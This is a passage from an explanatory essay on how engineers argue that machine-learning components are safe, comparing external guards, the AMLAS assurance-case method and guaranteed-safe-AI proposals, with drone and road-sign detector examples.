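The National Academies report recommends a way to make claims less dependent on how often each condition occurs. It calls for data sets that divide a task into scenarios and state how much harm a failure in each could cause. Developers would then train the system to keep its risk below a limit for a range of possible mixes of scenarios. If the drone crashes in at most 0.1% of landings in every scenario, its average crash rate is at most 0.1% for any mix of them, so the company needn't predict next year's weather. The company still has to assume that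 its list of scenarios is complete. According to Frueh, committee member Thomas Dietterich said at a webinar on the report that learned systems tend to fail when they encounter something new. He wants developers to have a process for detecting novelties, collecting data on them, and retraining and rechecking the system.

### Guard the learned part or prove it safe?

Engineers disagree about how much of the argument for safety should rest on the learned component itself. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue for relying on it as little as possible, because engineers can't yet understand its workings in enough detail. They urge engineers to pursue the safe use of AI instead of safe AI, by treating the learned component as an untrusted black box, checking its behaviour from outside, and adding independent layers of protection so that no single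 failure causes an accident.

The most serious objection is that a guard often needs the same ability as the system it guards. To stop a car from hitting a pedestrian, the guard has to detect the pedestrian, and nobody knows how to write that software by hand. Bloomfield and Rushby concede this and propose guards that use a different kind of learned perception from the main system, backed by successively simpler guards, the last of which is conventional software that engineers can fully check. This helps if the two perception systems make different mistakes, but a developer has to show that they do, and rare joint failures are as hard to measure as any other rare failure.

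Language models are also harder to guard, because a guard must recognise bad outputs. Ordinary software can check some outputs for errors, such as a delivery schedule that uses the same van twice. But Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that for correspondence or research, people struggle even to specify what a correct answer is.

Other researchers try to build the case for the learned component directly. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) present AMLAS, a method for producing an assurance case. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a stated claim about a system holds in a stated setting. The method's six stages cover the scope of the claim, the safety requirements, the data, the training, the verification and the deployment.

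Their main example is a road sign detector. Engineers first identify what could go wrong in the car as a whole. The detector could miss a stop sign, so that the car enters a junction at speed, or apply a sign meant for an exit to the main carriageway, so that the car stops on a motorway. The engineers turn these hazards into requirements for the detector, then into requirements for its training and test data. If verification later shows that the detector misses signs under certain conditions, they go back and revise the requirements or collect more data. They record their assumptions at each stage, and the final claim holds only where those assumptions hold.

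This is a considerable improvement on a single accuracy figure, because a critic can see which step lacks evidence. But a well-organised argument can't supply missing evidence. If the detector may miss only one stop sign in a billion, the verification stage needs as many test cases as any other test of that requirement. The best reply is that the requirement for the detector depends on the rest of the car. For example, a map of known stop signs could let the car tolerate a much less reliable detector. But AMLAS then relies on the surrounding system, much as Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. Paterson and colleagues also designed AMLAS for components that learn from labelled examples before deployment, not for large language models.

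The most ambitious proposal, guaranteed safe AI, aims for quantitative guarantees about an AI system's behaviour. It combines a formal safety specification, a mathematical model of the world and a verifier that checks the system against both. A proof would cover every case the world model describes, including cases no tester would have thought to try. Current methods can't prove such guarantees for a large network, but the verifier might only have to check the network's output. For example, checking a flight plan against a map of buildings is much easier than proving that the network that wrote it will never plan a collision.

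Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, object that the proposal explicitly covers only three of the eight steps engineers use to make critical systems safe: describing the environment, writing safety requirements and verifying the system against them. It leaves out the search for hazards, the check that the requirements deal with those hazards, and the overall assurance case, which in their experience are the hardest steps and the most likely to fail. They report that no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure of verification, because engineers had built what the requirements called for and the requirements were wrong. In the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for instance, the requirements had not dealt with a fault in a single sensor.

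This is a strong objection to a guarantee that rests on an incomplete world model. A proof that the drone avoids every building on its map offers no protection against a crane that went up yesterday. But the same objection applies to guards, since engineers can guard only against hazards they have identified. Also, the aviation record comes from conventional software, which engineers can understand in detail, so it doesn't show that verification would be the easy part for a learned system.

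The more convincing approach depends on the hazard. A guard that keeps the drone from tilting too far needs only a reliable tilt sensor and a few lines of code, and the company can make a good case for it without understanding the controller. But to prevent the drone from landing on a child, the guard has to recognise a child from above, in any clothing and any light. The company would have to use a learned detector for that, so it would need evidence about the detector itself.
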